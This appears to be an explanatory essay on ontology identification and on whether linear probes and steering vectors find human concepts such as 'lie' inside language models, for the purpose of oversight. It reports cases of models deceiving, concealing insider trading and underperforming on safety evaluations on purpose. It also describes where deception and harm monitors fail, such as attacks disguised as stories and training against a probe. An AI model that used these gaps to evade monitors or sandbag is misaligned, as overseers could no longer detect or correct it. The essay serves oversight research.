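# How concepts shared by humans and AI models would help oversight and ontology identification

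## What is ontology identification, and what would it mean for a model to share a human concept?

Ontology identification is the task of finding what, in an AI system's representation of the world, corresponds to a given human concept. A *concept* here is a distinction that a mind or a model draws and uses, such as "diamond" or "lie", and an *ontology* is the full set of concepts with which a person or a model represents the world. A neural network forms its ontology during training, as it learns internal quantities that help it do well on its training data. These quantities are unlabeled, so someone who wants the network to guard a diamond, or wants to know when it lies, has to work out which of them represent diamonds or lies, if any do.

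The task is relevant to *oversight*, in which people, or tools they trust, check what a model does, believes or aims at, and correct it. Overseers may try to detect deception from a model's internal state, change its behaviour by strengthening or weakening a named concept, state its goals in human terms, or translate its beliefs into terms that people understand. All of these assume that the model has concepts close to ours, though not all in the same sense.

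### The diamond maximiser

The best-known illustration is a thought experiment by the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015). *Diamond maximizer* asks how one could specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given a finite but physically impossible amount of computing power. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it looks easy to define as carbon atoms, each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The thought experiment isolates the difficulty of getting an agent to pursue a specific thing in the world, without the need to settle ethical questions or economise on computation.

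*Ontology identification problem*, the companion page on the alignment research reference site Arbital, divides that difficulty into two. With an *unknown substrate*, the programmers do not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. They can define carbon by its six protons, and protons by their quarks, but physics may have a deeper layer. With an *unknown representation*, they know what a diamond is but cannot find one inside the agent's model of its surroundings.

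AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, is an extreme case of the problem of unknown representation. It considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory input and relies on those that have predicted that input best. One such program might contain a model of the room that is accurate to the atom. But the programmers understand only the program's output, a prediction of what the webcam will show, and there is no general rule for counting the diamonds that an arbitrary program represents. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can hold such pictures up to its own webcam.

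A natural fix is for the programmers to dictate how the agent represents the world. Suppose they know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. They restrict the agent to hypotheses in which the world is made of classical atoms, and they write every carbon atom as an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with. They then tell the agent to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four type-6 objects. That number has a definite value in every world the agent can consider.

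Our universe is not one of those worlds. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it cannot conclude, as a chemist would, that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along. It can only consider worlds made of classical atoms, and the simplest one that still fits the data contains a gigantic computer, built out of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. So the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. It is hard to predict what the agent would actually do. As Arbital points out, an agent that gives zero probability to every world made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in such worlds and is indifferent to everything in them.

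We lack a rule for carrying a goal over from an old representation to a new one, and the page doesn't propose one. Any such rule would also have to decide cases such as carbon-14, and for concepts less clearly defined than carbon, those decisions involve values. The problem can arise without a revolution in physics. A realistic agent would represent an aeroplane as wings for one purpose and as atoms for another, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about quarks.

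Present-day networks learn their concepts, and one may well contain a concept of diamond, but people still have to find that concept and check that it is the right one. A commenter on the page thought the whole problem of ontology identification was an artifact of the toy example, because nobody sensible would write a model of the world by hand and mark the diamonds in it. The commenter argued that a system that learned from perception what a "programmer" is could use the same learning to find programmers under a new physical theory. This is a good objection to hand-coded goals, but it doesn't solve the problem of not knowing how a network represents a concept.

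### Looking for a concept inside a network

Researchers look for a concept in a neural network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from those numbers. According to *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), the most studied kind is the linear probe, a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word). A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept's effect on the model's behaviour.

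Researchers usually grade a detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms if its threshold is too low.

### Four meanings of "the model has the concept"

"Lie" is a useful example because overseers badly want this concept and because the human version is more complicated than it looks. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when they make a statement to someone else that they believe is false and intend the other person to believe. The statement need not be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner makes up a hiding place for his comrade, who turns out to be there, and the prisoner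 has still lied. When Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week, she answers that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him last night, so she misleads without lying. A servant who says "Madam is not at home" does not lie if he intends the visitor to understand only that the moment is inconvenient, but a husband who praises a dress he finds ugly does. Philosophers dispute these verdicts (some count misleading truths as lies, and others count silence), so the standard a model would have to meet is itself unclear in some cases.

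In the weakest sense, a model has a concept if someone can decode it from the model's activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, where one denial is true and the other is a lie. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, yet a probe on the activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. But the probe targets a "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes to be false, and the researchers deliberately leave aside any intention to deceive. That definition covers the servant's polite formula but not Mary's evasion.

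A stronger claim is that the model uses the concept in its own computation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, point out that an internal state can carry information that is relevant to a system's goals, and carry it in a convenient format, while the system makes no use of it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a worked example small enough to check by hand. A network takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three hidden values from them:

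- *h*₁ = *i* + *j*
- *h*₂ = *i* + *j* + *k*
- *h*₃ = *k*

Its output is 0·*h*₁ + 1·*h*₂ + 0·*h*₃. A probe on *h*₁ recovers the sum *i* + *j* without error. But *h*₁ has an output weight of zero, so an experimenter could replace it with any number without changing the output. A model could likewise represent the fact that its statement contradicts what it believes, but not use that representation in producing the statement.

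To count as used, an internal state must not only affect the model's behaviour but do so because of what it represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, where someone who navigates by the map uses the information it carries and someone who mops up milk with it does not. Steering experiments provide evidence of this kind of use. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports steering vectors that bring out or suppress particular sorts of lying. One direction runs between white and malicious lies, and another between lies of commission and lies of omission, though the traditional definition does not count omissions as lies. If steering along a direction changes the relevant behaviour and little else, that is a reason to think the model's computation uses something like the concept, though the model might not rely on that direction when it isn't being steered.

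Agreement on familiar cases cannot settle whether the model also draws the concept's boundary where people do in cases unlike any that have been checked. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and everything the linguist observes fits both. Probes have had a similar problem in practice. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes an early classifier that was trained only on affirmative sentences and separated true from false statements with high accuracy. Classifiers of that sort failed on sentences containing "not", because they had found something that matches truth in affirmative sentences but differs from it elsewhere.

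Behavioural tests suggest a similar gap for "lie". Models in *TactfulToM* (2025) were good at catching lies that contradict a stated fact but struggled with white lies, where the reader has to infer deception from the speaker's motives. These results are for 2025 models, and a model's answers are only indirect evidence of what it represents. Still, a model that treats a lie as a "statement that contradicts the record" would agree with people on a great many examples before it disagreed with them.

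Sometimes people also have no settled verdict for the model to match. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may be trying to make Alice believe something, or it may be acting on reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A model in a fictional scenario may be deceiving or acting a part, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes, in which case its odd statement is sincere. Without agreed labels for such cases, nobody can say whether the model's concept of deception has the same boundaries as the human one.

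Even a clear mismatch can be interpreted in two ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) requires a representation to carry information, be in use, and be capable of *mis*representing. So when a model's "lie" state is inactive during a white lie, the model may have our concept and have made a mistake, or it may have correctly applied a narrower concept. One missed lie isn't enough to tell which, but a systematic pattern of misses would favour the narrower concept.

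Finally, the model's goals may refer to the concept. A model can understand a word without aiming at what the word stands for, and *Learning values versus learning knowledge* uses chocolate bars to explain why. A system that learns the meaning of "chocolate bar" as a fact benefits from getting it right, but a system that must *produce* whatever satisfies its own definition benefits from a definition that is easy to satisfy. Similarly, a model could have an excellent concept of a lie and use it to predict what people will say, yet aim only to avoid statements that an overseer would catch.

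The approaches to oversight need different things from this list.

| Approach | Can people decode the concept? | Must the model use it? | Must its boundary match ours? | Must goals refer to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a concept with a probe | Yes | Preferably | Yes, on every kind of case the monitor will meet | No |
| Steering by a named concept | Enough to find a direction | Yes | Yes, or the push also moves other behaviour | No |
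| Stating goals in human terms | Only to check the result | Yes | Yes, even in cases the model itself seeks out | Yes |
| Translating the model's beliefs | Yes, perhaps by a complicated route | Yes, or some set of concepts from which people can compute ours | Not if people can compute ours from the model's | No |

A probe can work on a state that the model never uses, such as *h*₁ above, but the model's behaviour could then change while that state stayed the same, and the monitor would miss the change. Translation is the only approach that can tolerate a difference in boundaries between human and model concepts, because a translator can combine several of the model's concepts into a human one. An overall similarity score between a network's representations and people's doesn't answer any of the four questions. As Rane and colleagues note, matching geometry does not guarantee that a model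 uses human concepts in a human way.

### From shared concepts to alien representations

A *shared concept* is one that a model represents, uses in its own computation, and applies to nearly the same cases as people do, including unfamiliar ones. A model can share a concept without having goals that refer to it. It might share all the concepts that overseers care about. In *partial convergence*, it shares some human concepts, while others are missing, split, merged or differently bounded. For example, a model might have no concept of an intention to deceive, or it might represent spoken lies and deceptive omissions separately, or use one concept for both lies and honest mistakes.

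People differ from one another in these ways too. Young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one will say the tall glass holds more. They lack the adult concept of volume, and Rane and colleagues say this could make it hard to agree with a child on how to divide juice fairly.

The far extreme is *alien representation*, an internal representation onto which no translation of practical length can faithfully map human concepts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows that an unfamiliar ontology can still have a short translation. In the report's running story, the SmartVault, an AI guards a diamond and could fool the camera. Suppose a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while a model's variables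 record only what is present at each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space. The model has no concept of being in the vault, but a short procedure can supply it by searching the points for the diamond and checking which of the person's descriptions covers that point. In ARC's narrower sense, ontology identification is the search for this correspondence when the model reasons by inference in a probabilistic network of such variables.

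The positions in space are an example of a *lower-level* mismatch, in which the model works with finer parts than people do. The diamond maximiser faces the same mismatch when it learns about nuclei, as would a person who thinks in solid objects and fluids when dealing with an AI that represents the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this a helpful mental picture but do not think a deep mismatch over physics is very likely. In a *higher-level* mismatch, the model uses abstractions that people lack and leaves out the ones they care about. For example, it might forecast the course of a society from unfamiliar principles about memes without representing what any individual believes or wants, even though one could derive predictions about individuals from those principles.

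The ARC researchers worry most about a "messy" mismatch, one that can't be cleanly described as the model using higher-level or lower-level abstractions than ours, or perhaps even as a difference in abstractions. They point to large language models, in which researchers recognised some structures and computations but could not understand many others. They wrote in 2021 that the models might think mostly in human concepts that people had yet to locate, or that some of their thinking might be alien and have no short explanation. The vault example is easy because its translation is short, so a messy mismatch is the most likely source of alien representations. The researchers did not claim to know how important ontology identification is, and said it might be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty in getting models to report what they know.

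A model's concepts may differ from human ones more in some parts of an ontology than in others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that everyday perceptual concepts such as "dog" and "table" will survive as systems improve, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. (The essay uses "ontology identification" for a different problem, that of giving an agent a chosen ontology.) It expects more divergence in theoretical concepts, which people keep replacing, and in specialised concepts that an agent invents for its own purposes, as the inventors of chess did with "pawn". "Lie" fits none of these classes well. It is an everyday concept, but it depends on beliefs and intentions that nobody can see, so it is harder to get evidence that models draw its boundary where people do.

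## Do probes for deception and harm find a concept that the model shares with us?

A probe trained on one kind of lie usually detects new lies of that kind almost perfectly. It often does badly on other kinds, and sometimes ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. So the probe has clearly found something inside the model, but it is hard to work out what.

### Training a linear probe

Training a probe starts with texts that people have labelled, say 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) points out that earlier honesty benchmarks often conflate a model's lack of knowledge with deception. A probe trained on such labels would learn a mixture of the two.

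The researcher then runs each text through the model and records the activations at one layer. Every token yields a list of numbers, *x*. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, the list has 5,376 entries. The probe gives each entry a weight, and the weights together form a vector *w*. For a text of *n* tokens, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the simplest kind of probe as an average:

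score = (1/*n*) · (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

The probe then adds a constant *b* and passes the result *z* through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), to get the probability *p* that the text is deceptive. An optimiser adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the sum of −log *p* over the deceptive texts and −log(1 − *p*) over the honest ones, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The researcher chooses a threshold, and the probe flags any new text for which *p* exceeds it.

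*w* is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far a text's activations lie along it. Some researchers skip the fitting and get *w* by subtracting the mean activation of the honest texts from that of the deceptive ones. Running a probe takes very little extra compute, because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

Probing assumes that the human category used for the labels matches something the model represents, but training a probe doesn't test this. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on 1,200 responses, each represented by up to 5,376 numbers. When there are more numbers per example than there are examples, some direction will separate almost any labelling, even a random one, so a good fit to the training data is little evidence that the model shares the concept. A high score on new examples from the same source rules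 out luck, but the probe may still be detecting another feature that accompanies the label throughout that source.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

Much recent work builds on a design from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses. The researchers enter a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as the model's own reply in two conversations. In one, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other, a deceptive person. The words of the reply are identical, so the probe can only tell the two apart by what the instruction changed inside the model. Natarajan and colleagues also drop the last five tokens of each reply, so that the probe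 can't use whether the statement turns out to be true.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested their probe on cases where the model deceived without being told to, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, which is impressive for a probe trained only on simple facts. This is some of the best evidence that different deceptions have something in common inside a model. However, the probe also fired on some completely honest responses, and follow-up work found that similar probes flagged fiction and role-play.

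Probe accuracy seems to rise with model size. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models argue for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained probes on the activations at the last token. Probes on models with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. Probes on the larger ordinary models reached 70–80% accuracy, and those on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for step-by-step reasoning exceeded 90%. Small models were also less likely to follow the instruction to deceive. A classifier judged 66.5% of the smallest model's responses deceptive, against 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. This difference may explain part of the trend, despite the researchers' filtering.

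Boxo and colleagues also counted directions. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. These directions shouldn't be counted as separate concepts of deception, because a model can store one distinction redundantly, and an argument for a wrong answer probably differs from an argument for a right one in many ways, each of which could have its own direction. The researchers also doubt that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer captures true deception.

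A more basic worry about instructed lies is that the probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie. In 29–41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction and answered correctly. The probe scored these failed lies as high as the successful ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on both. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) inserted replies that stated no answer and so contained no lie, and probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

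Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect an *intent* to deceive. They may be right, and a probe for intent would be useful even when the lie fails. But a probe that detected only whether the prompt had asked for deception would fit their training data equally well, and Kumar thinks the identical scores favour this explanation.

### Other kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues found that probe performance depended mostly on the choice of instruction. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. On a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%.

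They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard honest-or-deceptive prompt gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The gain was largest on a dataset where models lie under pressure about facts they know. There, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe for "pressure dishonesty" scored 0.697.

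The 0.797 is inflated because the researchers used the test results to pick each winning probe. Two further checks suggest that the matching is partly real. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. On synthetic data for each kind of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three by chance.

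The probes for white lies, forgery and evasion gave highly correlated scores, although people usually think of a white lie and a forgery as very different acts. The probes for overt lies, partial truths and concealment formed another, looser cluster. If these clusters reflect how Gemma represents deception, it merges some kinds of deception that people distinguish.

Kumar's results are harsher. He trained probes on three kinds of deception in four sizes of Gemma 3 and tested each on the other two kinds. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters:

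| Training data | Tested on instructed false answers | Tested on role-play deception | Tested on answers that contradict the model's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play deception | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Answers that contradict the model's belief | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Each probe scores perfectly on the kind of deception it was trained on. The score of 0.147 is more informative than a score of 0.5 would be, because the probe usually ranked honest answers above lies. Retraining the probes at the layer best suited to the target kind did not improve transfer on average.

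Kumar considers four hypotheses about how the model encodes deception: as a single direction, as a space of several dimensions, as a cone (in which the opposite of a deceptive direction has no particular meaning), or only as a by-product of the model's uncertainty about its next word. He rejects the last because removing the effect of uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. The results for the cone were inconclusive, and he calls the support for a space of several dimensions weak.

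He also rejects the single direction, for two reasons. The much stronger one is the failed transfer in the table, which is evidence against a *universal* direction. The other is that probes restricted to the one direction along which activations varied most scored only 0.61–0.80, while probes given five such directions scored at least 0.908. This shows only that the useful direction is not the one with the most variance, because any linear probe, however many inputs it has, scores texts along one direction, *w*, and his full probes did this almost perfectly.

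A change of style can make a probe fail. When Kumar asked the 27-billion-parameter model to answer in unfamiliar styles, such as slang or Shakespearean English, a probe trained on plain answers fell to chance. Adding four other styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC on four unseen styles to 0.983, and he concludes that the probe failed because its training data was too narrow. But the improved probe also read a different layer, and most of the improvement came from that change. On the same unseen styles, a probe trained only on plain answers scores 0.485 at the original layer and 0.921 at the new one, so the varied training data added the remaining 0.062.

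Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined whether the relevant information is missing when a probe fails to transfer. They trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. They then restricted the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most, and trained new probes on each target dataset using only those directions.

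| Target dataset | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting insider trading | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Confirming insider trading when asked | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The information was there, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction. When Yoo and Skapars trained on role-play alone and restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 well-chosen components, its score rose to about 0.93 on insider-trading reports and about 0.83 on underperformance. They needed labelled examples from the target to choose the components, so these scores are a ceiling on what transfer could achieve. Having a language model choose the components instead, by reading examples and guessing which contrasts would generalise, closed 78% of the gap to that ceiling for insider-trading reports and 25% for underperformance.

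### Truth and the prescribed answer

Jayabahu built a small game that shows exactly how a probe learns the wrong thing. A system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Suppose a researcher wants a probe for the truth but only has examples of the model answering truthfully, so they train the probe only on the ally trials.

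The two quantities that these data fail to separate are *the true bit* and *the answer that the task prescribes*. If the secret bit is 1, the right answer to give an ally is also 1, and so on for every ally trial. The two labels are the same list of numbers, so training a truth probe and training a prescribed-answer probe are the same computation. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials the labels are opposites, and so for any one probe

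AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals on every trial tested. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial, with truth labels for each, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The 0.006 is what we would expect if the first probe had learned the prescribed answer rather than the truth.

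Checking the probe on more honest examples doesn't help. In one version of the game with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes both scored perfectly on ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts of data. The probe might also be reading a copy of the bit stated in the prompt, so he tried a version in which an instructed model had to work the bit out by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying. But the model lied only some of the time in that version, so it doesn't fully reproduce the main result. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving, which an overseer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

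Probes from the earlier literature have the same problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on three new datasets in which truth conflicts with something else a probe might have learned. In the first, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer the likely one. In the second, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. In the third, only the wrong answer obeys a formatting rule. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]". Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three.

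For this probe, von Klinski and colleagues deliberately defined lying differently from how people usually do. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as its default assistant, even when the user has asked the model to play a flat-earther. Under the traditional definition, an actor saying the same lines would not be lying. The researchers chose their definition for safety, because users see the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role.

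The most direct control is to compare replies with identical wording. Liars' Bench, a large collection of lies and honest answers by four models, includes a dataset of questions about hazardous subjects, where some models deny knowing answers that they do know. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that, for Llama 3.3 70B, checking whether a reply denies knowledge separates lies from honest replies in this dataset with an AUROC of 0.916, without looking inside the model. They therefore compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

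To find a direction for knowledge, they took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could (about unrecorded details of real places), and inserted the same denial after each. The difference in mean activations separated identically worded lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.793. That is modest, especially since the best random directions reached 0.733. Random directions could do this because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. The method worked better on Mistral (0.840, against 0.755 for the best random directions), barely worked on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

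An overseer would also need a usable threshold. An ordinary probe for instructed lies ranked the full set of Llama's hazardous-knowledge answers with an AUROC of 0.936. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to everyday instructions, the probe caught none of the 139 lies.

### Three readings of a failed transfer

A probe can fail for reasons unrelated to concepts, such as the choice of layer. Al Zami and colleagues found that the method that scored 0.936 on layer 40 of Llama scored 0.109 on layer 20, and Kumar's result on styles had a similar cause. If a probe still fails on a new kind of deception after a researcher has tried several layers, the model may lack the concept, "deception" may be several concepts, or the training data may have taught the probe the wrong one.

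*The model lacks the concept.* This is the worst case for oversight, but the least likely one for most of these datasets. Yoo and Skapars could read the distinction from target activations, and Natarajan and colleagues got an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets with probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Those scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a probe trained on the target dataset can learn its quirks (such as denials of knowledge) as easily as any other probe. The results with matched wording and with Jayabahu's mixed training are better evidence, but they concern knowledge and truth, which are only part of what makes something a lie.

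A lie, at its simplest, is a mismatch between what a model believes and what it states. A model might represent both without representing the mismatch. If it represented whether it believes a claim is true and whether it states that the claim is true along two separate directions, no linear probe could compute the mismatch from those two alone, because the mismatch is present when exactly one of them is "true" and absent when both or neither are. A broad linear probe for lying therefore needs the model to have computed the mismatch already. If a probe failed for this reason, an overseer could still read the belief and compare it with the reply.

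*Deception is several concepts.* Natarajan and colleagues favour this reading, and their specialised probes fit it, as does Kumar's table. But each of their training sets has its own prompts and accidental cues, and probes that had learned different cues would also fail to transfer. There is also evidence of a common core. On Llama, a probe trained on one of six datasets averaged 0.732 on the others, while a probe trained on five averaged 0.850 on the one left out, or 0.915 without the hazardous-knowledge set. The weights of Yoo and Skapars' restricted probes also transferred from role-play to insider trading, which would be surprising if the two had nothing in common.

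However, the common core may be wider than deception. Al Zami and colleagues also built directions from the difference between characters that the model had role-played. When the hazardous-knowledge set is excluded, the direction that transferred best of all was the difference between sycophantic characters and their opposites, none of which were deceptive characters.

*The training data picked out the wrong concept.* Researchers have demonstrated this by setting two candidate concepts against each other and seeing the probe follow the wrong one. It also explains scores far below 0.5 well, because a probe that tracks something correlated with honesty will give reversed results when that correlation reverses. It may explain one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, in which the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions favour the company's reputation. The model answers a question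 about the 737 MAX truthfully, and the standard probe flags the answer. The researchers suggest that the probe flags truth-telling as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which is close to Jayabahu's prescribed answer.

To tell the readings apart, researchers could collect examples of several kinds of deception, such as fabrication, omission and false denial of knowledge. Within each kind, they would vary the other features a probe might be detecting, independently of whether the reply is deceptive: whether the prompt asks for deception, whether the reply obeys instructions, which words it uses, and whether a character holds the stated belief. They would then train two probes for each kind and test both on unseen examples of that kind.

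| Why the original probe failed | Probe trained on the same kind of deception | Probe trained on all the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the concept | Near chance | Near chance |
| Deception is several concepts | High | Near chance or reversed |
| The original data picked out the wrong concept | High | High |

Intermediate scores in the last column would mean that the kinds overlap. I expect this from the leave-one-out results above, but those datasets were not balanced in this way, so they can't settle the question. On present evidence, the clearest failures occur because the probes found the wrong concept. We don't yet know whether a single concept would remain after fixing those failures.

 

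Even a high score in both columns would show only that people can decode the concept. Jayabahu found that, at one layer, the probe that was better at detecting truth was less effective at changing the model's answers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that how well a method detects deception can differ from how well it controls it. All of these deception studies use open-weight models rather than the most capable ones. A model trained against a probe can also learn to keep deceiving while the probe's score stays low.

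### Probes for harmful requests

Harm probes have been used more in practice than deception probes. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

Cybersecurity experts decided what counted as "harmful" by labelling short attack prompts and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Training on both separates harmfulness from the topic of hacking, much as Jayabahu's rival trials separate the truth from the prescribed answer.

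The simplest probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The long prompts were mostly computer code, often hundreds of thousands of tokens long, so a short harmful request hardly changed the average. Another linear probe, trained in the same way but scored by the highest value of a running average, missed only 1.73% of the long attacks. So the weights did respond to the harmful request, and averaging over all tokens had hidden the response. But the false alarm rate on harmless conversations about security rose from 8.20% to 75.41%.

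The probe they selected for further tests weights the tokens within short windows and uses the score of the highest-scoring window. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. They wanted false alarms on ordinary traffic to be very rare, and when choosing thresholds they weighted these errors ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

The selected probe still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65% when prompted to classify the same requests, so the model seems to recognise some disguised attacks that the probe can't detect from its activations. Part of the gap arises because the prompted model flagged requests more readily. It also flagged 14.09% of the short hard negatives, against 6.71% for the probe. Kramár and colleagues combined the two by using the probe's result in clear cases and sending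 the uncertain 8% or so to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

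## Does steering by a named concept show that the model uses it?

A deception probe can read a state that has no influence on what the model does. To test for influence, researchers change the activations and watch the behaviour. If pushing the activations along a "deception" direction makes a model lie more, then something along that direction affects lying. But that something may not be the concept of deception, and the model may not rely on it when its activations are left unchanged.

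### Building a steering vector

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, describe the simplest recipe. A researcher collects some texts that express a concept and others that don't, runs them all through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference of means:

*v* = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

While the model writes a new reply, the researcher adds *αv* to the activation *h* at each token, and the later layers compute from the sum. A positive *α* should strengthen the concept and a negative *α* should weaken it. Researchers find a good size for *α* by trial and error.

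The vector contains everything that differed on average between the two sets of texts. Imagine a model with only two numbers per token, where the first tracks whether a reply is deceptive and the second tracks whether the model is playing a character. The honest examples average (2, 2). Most of the deceptive examples come from role-play, so they average (6, 5), and

*v* = (6, 5) − (2, 2) = (4, 3)

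Adding *v* to an honest reply at (1, 1) moves it to (5, 4). The researcher calls *v* a deception vector, but it also raises role-play by three units for every four units of deception. If both sets had contained the same amount of role-play, the second numbers would have cancelled and *v* would have been (4, 0).

The mixture can also lead to a false conclusion about whether the model uses a concept. Suppose this model lies only when its character would, so that its tendency to lie is 0·*h*₁ + 1·*h*₂. Adding (4, 3) raises that tendency by 3, and the replies become more deceptive. The increase comes entirely from the role-play part of the vector, so the clean vector (4, 0) would have had no effect. But the researcher would naturally infer that the model uses its representation of deception.

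### What an intervention adds to a probe

When steering changes the output, it still shows that the later layers respond to something in the vector, which a probe can't show. Pushing on an idle state, such as the hidden value with an output weight of zero in the first section, would not change the output.

Adding a concept's vector tests whether more of that direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the model needed the direction. Successful steering by addition therefore tells us little about how the model normally produces the behaviour. A large steering coefficient *α* can also produce activations that never occur in ordinary use, in which case the behaviour may come from a disrupted network rather than from a stronger concept. A vector that works on short questions might not work in a long conversation or on an unfamiliar task.

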